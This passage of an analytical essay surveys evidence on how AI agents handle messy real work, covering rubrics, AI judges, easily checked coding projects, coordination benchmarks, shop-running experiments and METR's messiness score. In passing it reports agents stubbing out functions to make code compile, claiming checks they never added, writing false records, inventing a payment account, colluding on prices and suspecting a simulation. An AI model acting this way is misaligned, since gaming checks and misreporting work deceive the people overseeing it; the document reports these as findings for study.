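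We can therefore learn little about a borderline paper from a single rejection. But the two agent-written papers scored at the bottom of the scale, and both human reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. At launch, however, the evaluators were rejecting almost everything, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them (0.975² + 0.025²). The figure therefore doesn't show how well evaluators agree on work that is nearly good enough, which will become more common as the models improve.

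An AI system's acceptance rate should not be compared with 100%, because judges turn down some good work. If an AI system were as good as the past contributors to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, the maintainers of those projects would have accepted only about 68% of its patches. Someone who saw only the raw score would think the system failed about a third of the time.

### Turning unwritten standards into rubrics

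Writing the standards down in a rubric can make judgements more consistent. An expert lists everything a good result must have, and a person or a model checks the work against the list. The agent usually doesn't see the rubric. If it did, the task would be much closer to a well-posed problem, and the test would no longer measure whether the agent knows what people in the field expect.

Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each freelance project and gave them up. An agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, where much of what a client wants is hard to specify. Their evaluators now judge each project as a whole and give written reasons.

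A rubric can also be stricter than the person who asked for the work. In one *ShellBench* task, the agent chooses a restaurant for four people, two of whom have food allergies. The user asks for a short note that names the files behind the decision on budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152 (28.6%). In 331 runs, the only failure was that the note didn't name the required files. The rubric requires five records, including a spreadsheet of past dinners and a booking email. A good recommendation that cites only four of them gets the same failing mark as a recommendation of a closed restaurant. The user did ask for sources, but few people would find a good recommendation useless because one was missing.

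Koc and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by rescoring the runs without the criteria on naming sources and on outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, went from 18.8% to 38.4%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, because an agent that relies on an outdated file can cause real trouble. But they show that an absolute score on unwritten standards depends heavily on which criteria the rubric includes.

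Even with a rubric, the grader can make mistakes. *ShellBench* used GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, as its grader. The model agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 individual decisions. Its reports of safety failures were less reliable, and people confirmed only 10 of the 17 in the sample. The 9.9% of otherwise correct runs that failed on safety may therefore include many false alarms. In a separate check, the AI grader graded 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

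AI judges can also err in the other direction and be too lenient when they assess a whole project. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human decisions on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while humans accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To notice that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right program, and AI systems still operate such software poorly.

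These errors also matter for training. METR suggested in 2025 that the gap between passing tests and producing usable work might not last if AI judges became good enough to train models on qualitative standards. But if a judge accepts a convincing picture without opening the file, a model trained against it would learn to make convincing pictures whether or not the files are usable.

Better judges would still need a standard to apply, and people don't always know their standards in advance. Simon's architect discovered many of the requirements for a house while designing it, and clients discover some of theirs when they look at finished work. The woman who commissioned the ring may never have thought about prongs until she saw some that looked wrong. An expert who has rejected many rings can add prongs to the rubric, but the next design may have a fault that nobody has seen before.

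## Tasks with and without a cheap way to check progress

The client with the engagement ring could judge the design only after someone had modelled it, and a designer can't show her a new version every minute. A programmer with a good set of tests, by contrast, can find out within seconds whether a change worked. A task is cheaply checkable if the AI system can test its own progress quickly, at little expense and as often as needed. AI agents have completed some very large projects of this kind.

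A problem can be well posed without being easy for the model to check. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that the grader can verify at once, but the model can't try out answers on the grader before it submits one.

### How an agent tests and repairs its work

Suppose an agent has to write a program that counts the days between two dates. It first writes a test with 50 pairs of dates and the correct answers. It then writes the program, runs the test and finds that four answers are off by one, all for periods that include 29 February. It corrects the leap-year rule and runs all 50 again, which also shows whether the correction broke anything that worked before. It repeats these steps until every answer is right, then adds harder dates to the test.

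A rough calculation shows how much checking matters on a long task. Suppose the task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the agent can't check anything, its chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If a test reveals every mistake and the agent can redo each failed step once, a step stays wrong only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), and the chance of success rises to about 96%.

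The test's accuracy and speed also matter. If the test misses a fifth of the mistakes, the agent succeeds only about 67% of the time, even with unlimited retries, because the missed mistakes stay in the work. In a week of non-stop work, an agent could run a one-minute test about 10,000 times, but an eight-hour test only 21 times.

The calculation assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is optimistic if the agent has misunderstood something. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly because harsher tasks would have made it more expensive to measure how long humans take. Real work is often less forgiving, especially against an opponent, as in chess, where one blunder can lose the game.

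### Greenblatt's estimates

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 blog post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI systems' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. He had expected it to be only about 4 times longer, and he now considers a ratio well above 100 plausible. On tasks chosen at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks the horizon is 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite.

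For a system with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks, these ratios imply a horizon of about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, on tasks where progress is easy to check, and roughly two hours on an AI company's internal tasks.

These figures are for a 50% success rate. Greenblatt expected that at the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on tasks where progress is easy to check, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. He attributes most failures to differences between tasks, since some are much harder for AI than others that take people just as long.

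Greenblatt explains the advantage by sorting tasks into three kinds, according to who can easily check the result. AI systems do best on tasks they can check themselves, such as making a program pass tests that they can run. They do less well when only the people training or evaluating them can easily check the result. Many benchmark questions are like this, including the issues in SWE-bench, whose tests the agent never sees. AI systems do worst on tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as deciding whether a research paper has enough evidence for its claims. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between the first and second kinds of task than between the second and third.

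Greenblatt gives two reasons why AI performs better on tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train a model more effectively on such tasks, because they can let it make many attempts and reward the ones that pass. An agent can also keep repairing its work during the task. The training advantage applies to any task that developers can check, even if the agent can't. So if he is right about where performance falls most, repair during the task probably accounts for more of the advantage than training does.

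Ease of checking may not explain the whole 20-fold ratio. Greenblatt points out that the tasks AI systems still fail in METR's suite are not typical software engineering, and that incremental improvement works better on some tasks than on others. He also thinks that better software for running the agents would raise their scores on METR's tasks, but not enough to close most of the gap.

These are one person's estimates, and they rest partly on two software projects he has not identified, so nobody else can judge how hard the projects were or how good the results are. Greenblatt gave AI agents these projects, which were easy to check and which he thinks would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they came close to matching or beating a commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and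 missing features. Code quality was generally low.

Greenblatt also spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents on what to pursue, how to measure progress and which infrastructure to use, some of which he reused for other projects. He later had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to continue when they treated the work as finished. He thinks poor choices like these did little lasting damage because the agents kept improving the work.

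Being able to check progress easily helped much less when the task required good ideas. Greenblatt gave the same kind of system an AI research problem that was easy to check, but the agents had to improve on something that experts had already optimised. He tentatively estimates that they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding promising ideas and choosing among them.

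Greenblatt thinks that relatively little current AI research is cheap to check and also needs few new ideas. For example, researchers may have to run an expensive experiment to find out whether a faster way of training a large model works. His estimate for internal tasks is therefore probably more useful than the 20-fold ratio for predicting how soon AI could automate that research.

### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

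Other people can examine the evidence from MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark's launch in June. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The 25 programs range from compression tools to software for biologists.

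The agent can read the program's documentation and run the original on any input. It can also run its own version against a set of visible tests at any time. Epoch AI explains that an agent with access to all the tests could pass them by storing the expected outputs in a table, so the designers hide 34% of them on average. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden ones.

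This set-up removes almost all ambiguity about requirements. To find out what the program should do with an empty file, the agent can run the original on one. The analyst with the sales report has no such way to find out what "wrong" means. The original program's developers decided what it should do, and the benchmark's designers collected hundreds or thousands of tests for each program. The agent still has to work out how to organise the code.

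According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, for a rarely used command that changes date labels, so they didn't solve the task under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch reasonably considers them near-perfect.

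The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Developers have since released stronger models. The benchmark also allows large budgets by design. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many coding benchmarks allow about $1 to $10 per task.

The original programs' source code is public, so the models may have seen it during training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they didn't appear to have memorised and failed to rebuild others that they did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch can't rule out some effect.

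### A C compiler written by Claude

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a computer can execute. He ran each agent in an endless loop. In each session, the agent claimed a problem, worked on it, merged its changes with those of the other agents, and stopped. A new session then started on another problem, with no record of the earlier work except the code and notes in the shared files.

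After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model costs, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites Carlini used.

Progress on the C compiler was easy to check because C is an established language with good test suites and other compilers to compare against. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But the agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

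Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used C compiler. He used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the cause by giving some of those files back to GCC and trying again. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

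Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, the feedback and the rest of the agents' working environment. He wrote that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. He watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. He also kept the test output short and let agents run a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, since they would otherwise spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

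The agents fell short on code size and speed, even though both are easy to measure. One part of the compiler had to produce code that fitted within 32 kilobytes, but its output was over 60, so the finished compiler uses GCC for that step. Carlini gave one agent the job of making the compiled programs efficient, but they were still less efficient than GCC's output with all its optimisations turned off. He tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations without fully succeeding, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

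### Moving Bun to another programming language

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents used an early version of Claude Fable 5 and cost about $165,000.

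The new version was meant to behave like the old one, and Bun already had a large test suite to check this. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On one type of Linux machine, they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The Rust compiler provided another check. It listed about 16,000 errors, and up to 64 agents at a time worked through them. Two days after the first complete automated test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

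But successful compilation was a misleading measure of progress when the agents treated it as the goal. When Sumner asked them to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do what the functions were meant to do. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

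Sumner made the main decisions himself, choosing to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which produced a written guide for the agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he monitored the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. In an early run, for example, agents used commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he banned those commands.

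The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder value that lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Nineteen bugs is few for a change of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

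Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner, like Carlini, was writing about his employer's product. But some of the outcome is easy to confirm. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

MirrorCode, the C compiler and the Bun port all had an existing program to imitate or compare against. Earlier developers had already settled most questions about what the software should do, which is much of the structuring that Simon described. Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages and compiler tools, reached a related conclusion when he reviewed the C compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises his view that AI is automating the writing of code, including rewrites and translations, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

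### Whether such projects are as long as they look

These projects may be less demanding than their total human working time suggests. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one reader proposed instead measuring how long each person would have to stay on a project if there were an endless supply of replacements. When tests and a reference program already exist, a newcomer can pick one failing test, use the reference program to see what should happen, write the missing piece, and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke.

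If a newcomer can make a useful contribution in a few days, a large team of people who know little about the project could finish it together. By this measure, a project that would take one person a year is more like a collection of tasks that each take a few days or a week. The reader expected such a team to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to write code that is hard to maintain, as AI agents often do.

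The C compiler fits this description well. Each session started with almost no context, and the finished program comes to only about 50 lines per session. The agents also stopped making progress on the Linux kernel until Carlini found a way to divide the work. The Bun port could also be divided, first by file and later by error message or failing test.

MirrorCode fits less well because the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program before it can fill in the parts. But once it has a structure, it can work through the failing tests one at a time.

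Greenblatt broadly agreed with the objection and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days by this measure. But his original estimates assume that the AI system costs no more than human workers would, so they don't depend on unlimited labour. He also argued that a system able to do a week's work at a time could have a large effect if many valuable projects can be divided into pieces of that size. The disagreement matters most for long projects that are hard to divide. If AI agents succeed mainly because the work comes in small pieces, they will do much worse on such projects, even with a good test.

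### When every check is costly

Some tasks have a definite answer but give the solver few chances to check progress. Kwa and colleagues describe two METR tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", in which the agent must guess a hidden mathematical function. It can probe the function for information but must use probes sparingly. These were among the hardest tasks for AI models relative to the time they took people.

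Suppose an agent is trying to identify a function and finds that the inputs 2 and 4 return 4 and 16. The function could be x² or 2ˣ. Trying 3 would distinguish them, since x² gives 9 and 2ˣ gives 8. If the agent could easily test every whole number up to 100, it would soon discover a wrong guess. When it can test only a few inputs, it has to think of the rival explanation first and then choose an input that would rule one out.

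Kwa and colleagues found that, without clear feedback or an easy way to verify their work, all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether their solutions were correct. They based this on transcripts of models released by early 2025. Two tasks are too few to show how large the effect is, and hidden functions may also be hard for other reasons. But the tasks have fixed answers and automatic graders, so unclear requirements and unwritten standards can't easily explain why the models did so badly.

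## Coordinating with other people

An agent can run a software test at any hour, as often as it likes, and get the same result, but it can't rely on other people in the same way. In the sales report example, only the colleague who entered the data knows which returns he counted, but he is travelling and may not reply before two o'clock. The head of the northern region doesn't want his number to fall, so his account of it may be slanted. If the analyst promises the finance director a corrected table by one, the director will build her slides around it. Someone may also upload new invoices while the analyst is still checking the old ones.

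Contests exclude almost all coordination with other people. IMO contestants work alone and can send the jury questions only during the first half hour. Researchers have tested how much working with other people lowers an AI system's performance by giving it the same work alone and with others.

### Talking a customer through a repair

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a phone company in which the agent often can't fix the problem alone. The agent can look up a customer's account and switch on roaming. GPT-4.1 plays the customer, who holds the phone and can check its status bar, restart it or turn off aeroplane mode. If mobile data isn't working, the agent has to ask the customer what the phone shows, combine the answer with the account records, and tell them what to change. A program then checks whether the phone works.

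For comparison, Barres and colleagues gave the agent both sets of tools and let it repair the phone itself. Across 114 tasks, working through the customer lowered success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a customer, so it must have solved about 52% without one.

Difficulty in guiding the customer may not explain the whole drop. When the agent worked alone, it also got a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success. The simulated customer made mistakes too, and in 3 of 50 conversations they made the task impossible. At that rate, such mistakes could account for up to about 6 of the 18 points GPT-4.1 lost.

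The drop was largest on short repairs, at 30 to 40 points. On repairs that needed more than seven actions, agents working with a customer hardly ever succeeded, but the drop was under 20 points because they also did badly alone. All the models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures may be a poor guide to current ones.

### Two agents working on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents can agree with each other. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to the same software. The features are compatible but affect overlapping or interdependent code. In the solo version, one agent adds both. In the team version, each agent gets one feature, works on its own copy of the code, and can message the other at any time. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

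Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing all the work. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages but didn't succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't communicate.

The messages did reduce clashing edits. When an agent opened with a plan, 29.4% of runs had a clash, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. In one run, two agents divided up the lines and still failed because they had never discussed the values their code would use.

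Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one said it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as by leaving a direct question unanswered.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some of this drop would reflect the extra work. If every feature also had the same independent chance of working, 68.6% for two features would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder, though the experiment was small.

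Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they didn't test any people on the tasks. Their set-up was also stricter than most software projects. Neither agent could see the other's code or fix the combined code after the merge. The agents that wrote the C compiler, however, merged their changes as they worked.

### Simulated colleagues

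*TheAgentCompany* (2024) places an agent in a small simulated software company where language models play the other employees. In one task, the agent moves unfinished work to the next planning period, notifies the people responsible, runs a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and uploads a report. A simulated project manager then comments on the report, and the agent has to revise it.

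According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the grader gives partial credit for completing part of a task. The overall score therefore combines coordination with coding and paperwork and can't show how much the colleagues matter. Models reached 66% in the experiment by Pu et al., but on only a selection of these tasks. *WorkWorlds* (2026) adds that the simulated company lacks a real firm's history and the differing views of its employees.

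*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) does more to isolate the effect of colleagues. The study ran 18 models on 240 tasks, each in three versions. The model works first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where one colleague causes a problem, for instance by withholding a fact or pushing for a shortcut. That colleague follows a fixed script, while other language models play the rest of the team. The study scores a model only on tasks it can solve alone.

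The strongest models had little trouble with ordinary teamwork. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost about 3 points in a calm team and another 25 when a colleague caused a problem. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost 17 and 42 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 76.6%, which rose to 82.2% with more reasoning.

The flagship models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a colleague pushed for something unsafe or tried to hide misconduct, but they were poor at holding firm in a negotiation. They found the best deal for the team in every run when working alone, in 84% of runs with a reasonable partner, and in only 14% when the partner pressed them and threatened to walk away. The failures were mostly mild, since the deals reached under pressure were still worth 95% of the best possible total on average.

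In other tests, the model has to notice something that nobody has asked it to deal with. In one, a supplier emails a purchasing team that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, the same day that an absent colleague's £18,640 order is due to be placed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the order in the team's queue and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the email four times but protected only its own orders. In an earlier round of tests, three leading models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones, when they had their own work to do and routine messages kept arriving.

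Colleagues also leave work for others to finish. When flagship models took over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record, they passed 81% of the tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

Wu and colleagues built 94 of the tasks from real-world records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. Models scored 10.4 points lower on average on the adapted tasks than on those built from real-world records, but the ranking of the models was almost the same on both groups.

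This result shows that basing a task on a real event doesn't necessarily make it harder for AI. It isn't evidence that real teamwork is easier than a benchmark, because Wu and colleagues turned every record into a short exercise with an outcome that a program could check, which removed much of the original mess. The type of situation may also matter, since accident reports were the easiest source and negotiations, all from existing datasets, were among the hardest.

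### A simulated shop and a real one

The company Andon Labs has tested AI agents as shopkeepers with both simulated and real customers. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, and a language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products, so the simulated customers can't complain, haggle or ask for anything.

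Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than its starting balance. Agents forgot orders or tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed. When it found that it was still paying the $2 daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

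In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees messaged Claude and talked it into giving them discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Claude sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

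The simulation couldn't have revealed Claude's tendency to give in to requests like these, because the simulated customers had no way to make them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real machines with more than 500 users, describes a more extreme case. An agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

Other failures don't depend on real customers. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis. Claude had a similar breakdown in the simulation, when it tried to reach the FBI.

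A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the real shop largely eliminated its loss-making weeks with newer models, better tools and a requirement to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which helped, but they found other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive. Claude believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job.

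The comparison between the simulated and real shops isn't controlled, because they used different models and the real agents had different tools. Many of the real customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed trying to fool the agent, which Andon Labs acknowledges may have made the test less realistic. Customers in an ordinary office would probably make fewer absurd requests, but human shopkeepers also deal with people who lie to them.

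Andon Labs has since made the simulation messier. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the additions. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year, much more than the best models, though the figure does not come from a person playing.

In another version, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent here has to judge whether its competitors will keep their word, which the original formula for customers did not require.

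### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Most of these experiments use simulated people, who are often easier to deal with than real ones. The customer in τ²-bench has nothing to do except talk to the agent and follow its instructions. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with incomplete instructions, the simulated user knew every missing detail. A real manager may be in a meeting, misremember what she agreed to last week, or change her mind.

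Simulated people also make mistakes that a real person probably wouldn't. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of conversations in an airline test and 40% in a shopping test. The errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shopping conversations. The phone customers made errors in only 16% of conversations, because the simulated phone limited what they could do.

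The customer's personality also affected the results. Agents did better with a friendly office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. A customer with no described personality was often at least as hard to help as the librarian. Simulated people could therefore make an AI system look better or worse than it would with real people, by an amount that may differ from test to test.

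A script avoids some of these problems, because every model faces the same colleague. Wu and colleagues note that real teammates vary more. Their scripted colleague also changes its behaviour only when AI judges decide that the model has said the right kind of thing, whereas a real colleague might respond to a hint.

Models may also behave differently if they realise that the people they are dealing with are simulated. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described how a model had started to consider that it was in a simulation when making business decisions. A model that cheats a simulated customer might treat a real one better, but we can't tell from the simulation alone.

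Few results compare AI systems with people doing the same collaborative work. Wu and colleagues didn't give their benchmark to people, but on six tasks they compared the models' results with those of people in the studies the tasks were based on. On three of the six, every model they compared succeeded in every run and did better than the people in those studies. In 13 negotiations based on real ones, only one human pair had reached the best joint deal, while the flagship models reached it in 24% of runs. But the people were bargaining for their own points, so they had less reason to look for it.

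In another of the six tasks, a team pools clues to work out who caused a car crash. In the original study, 93% of human groups chose the right driver, and every flagship model did so when its colleagues cooperated. When a colleague became upset and went quiet, the models were right in only 20% of runs. The human groups didn't face that problem, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have handled it better.

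## Scoring how messy a task is

The experiments with incomplete instructions, customers and colleagues each changed one feature of the work and measured the effect. Kwa and colleagues instead listed sixteen ways real work tends to be messier than METR's test tasks, counted how many applied to each task, and found that AI agents did worse on tasks with higher counts. It is less clear what the count measures and how far the result extends beyond METR's own tasks.

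### METR's sixteen factors

A factor made the list only if it was a plausible reason why real tasks are systematically harder than METR's and seemed likely to affect how well agents perform. The table describes each factor in plain words.

| Factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents a complete real job or comes from a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier piece |
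| Limited resource | The agent must make good use of something it can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return the task to its starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an early mistake that permanently lowers the achievable score |
| Changing environment | Things that matter to the result change even if the agent does nothing |
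| Unclear causes | The agent has trouble telling whether it caused an effect or something else did |
| Scoring not fully automatic | A program alone can't fully score the result |
| Implied purpose | The result must be useful as well as meet the stated conditions, and the scoring checks this |
| Unclear scoring | The instructions leave out something about the scoring, so the agent can't be sure what to aim for |
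| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent or a program takes advantage of the agent's poor choices |
| No check provided | The agent has no ready-made way to test its answer as it works, and testing it takes real effort |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others as events happen, or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or the code it works through, or build itself a new tool |
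| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out something it couldn't be expected to know, for instance by probing an unfamiliar system |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or feature accounts for much of the difficulty |

Two contractors and one researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the 104 longer tasks in METR's suite, which come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. They skipped the 66 single-step tasks that take people less than a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, so it can range from 0 to 16.

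The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

The analyst's sales report would score about 8. It is a real job, new invoices may arrive while she works, and no program can fully score the result. The figures have to be usable in the meeting, the sender hasn't explained what would count as fixed, and the analyst has no ready-made test. She also has to find out about the merged territories and deal with colleagues before two o'clock. So an ordinary office request can be as messy as anything in METR's suite. The number theory question would score 1 or 2.

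### How much success falls as the score rises

To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate, which is an agent's actual success rate on a task minus the rate the horizon formula predicts from the task's length. If the formula predicts 60% and the agent succeeds 45% of the time, its excess success rate is −15 percentage points.

They then fitted a straight line to the excess success rates and messiness scores of the HCAST tasks. The line has a slope of −0.081, so each extra point of messiness goes with a drop of about 8 percentage points in excess success. The R² is 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks. The rest comes from chance and other factors that make a task unusually hard or easy for AI.

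Some of these other influences seem to affect different models in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between two models' excess success rates, so when one model did worse than expected on a task, others tended to as well.

The paper defines excess success in two ways. In the caption of the messiness plot, it is the difference between the observed and predicted success rates. In an appendix on correlations between models, it is that difference divided by the predicted rate. Each additional point of messiness corresponds to a drop of 8.1 percentage points under the first definition, and a smaller drop of 8.1% of the predicted rate under the second. The regression probably uses the first definition, because that is the one given with the plot.

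The next table shows the success rates each definition implies, assuming the line crosses zero at the average score of 3.2. A task of average messiness then has the success rate predicted from its length.

| Success predicted from length | Definition | Score 3 | Score 6 | Score 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Difference | 62% | 37% | −11% |
| 60% | Ratio | 61% | 46% | 17% |
| 20% | Difference | 22% | −3% | −51% |
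| 20% | Ratio | 20% | 15% | 6% |

For a task with a predicted success rate of 60%, raising the messiness score from 3 to 6 lowers the success rate by about 24 percentage points under the first definition and 15 under the second. With the slope of 0.86 used earlier in the horizon formula, the first drop is about what we would expect from tripling the task's length, and the second from doubling it.

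The negative numbers are impossible. One of them appears at a score of 6, well within the range of METR's tasks, so a straight line is only a rough description even within that range. Kwa and colleagues use the line only to give an intuitive idea of the size of the effect.

No tasks have a score of 12, so we can't check the line there. A curve that can't fall below zero could fit the existing data about as well and give a very different estimate. Suppose each point of messiness multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, and success falls from 62% at a score of 3 to 37% at a score of 6, as in the first row. Success at a score of 12 would then be about 8%, compared with −11% for the straight line and 17% under the ratio definition. We can't determine from the regression which of these, if any, is right, so it gives no usable estimate for a research paper.

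### Progress on cleaner and messier tasks

A steady penalty for messiness would matter less if AI systems were improving as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier half to compare progress on each. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier half had levelled off or was much slower.

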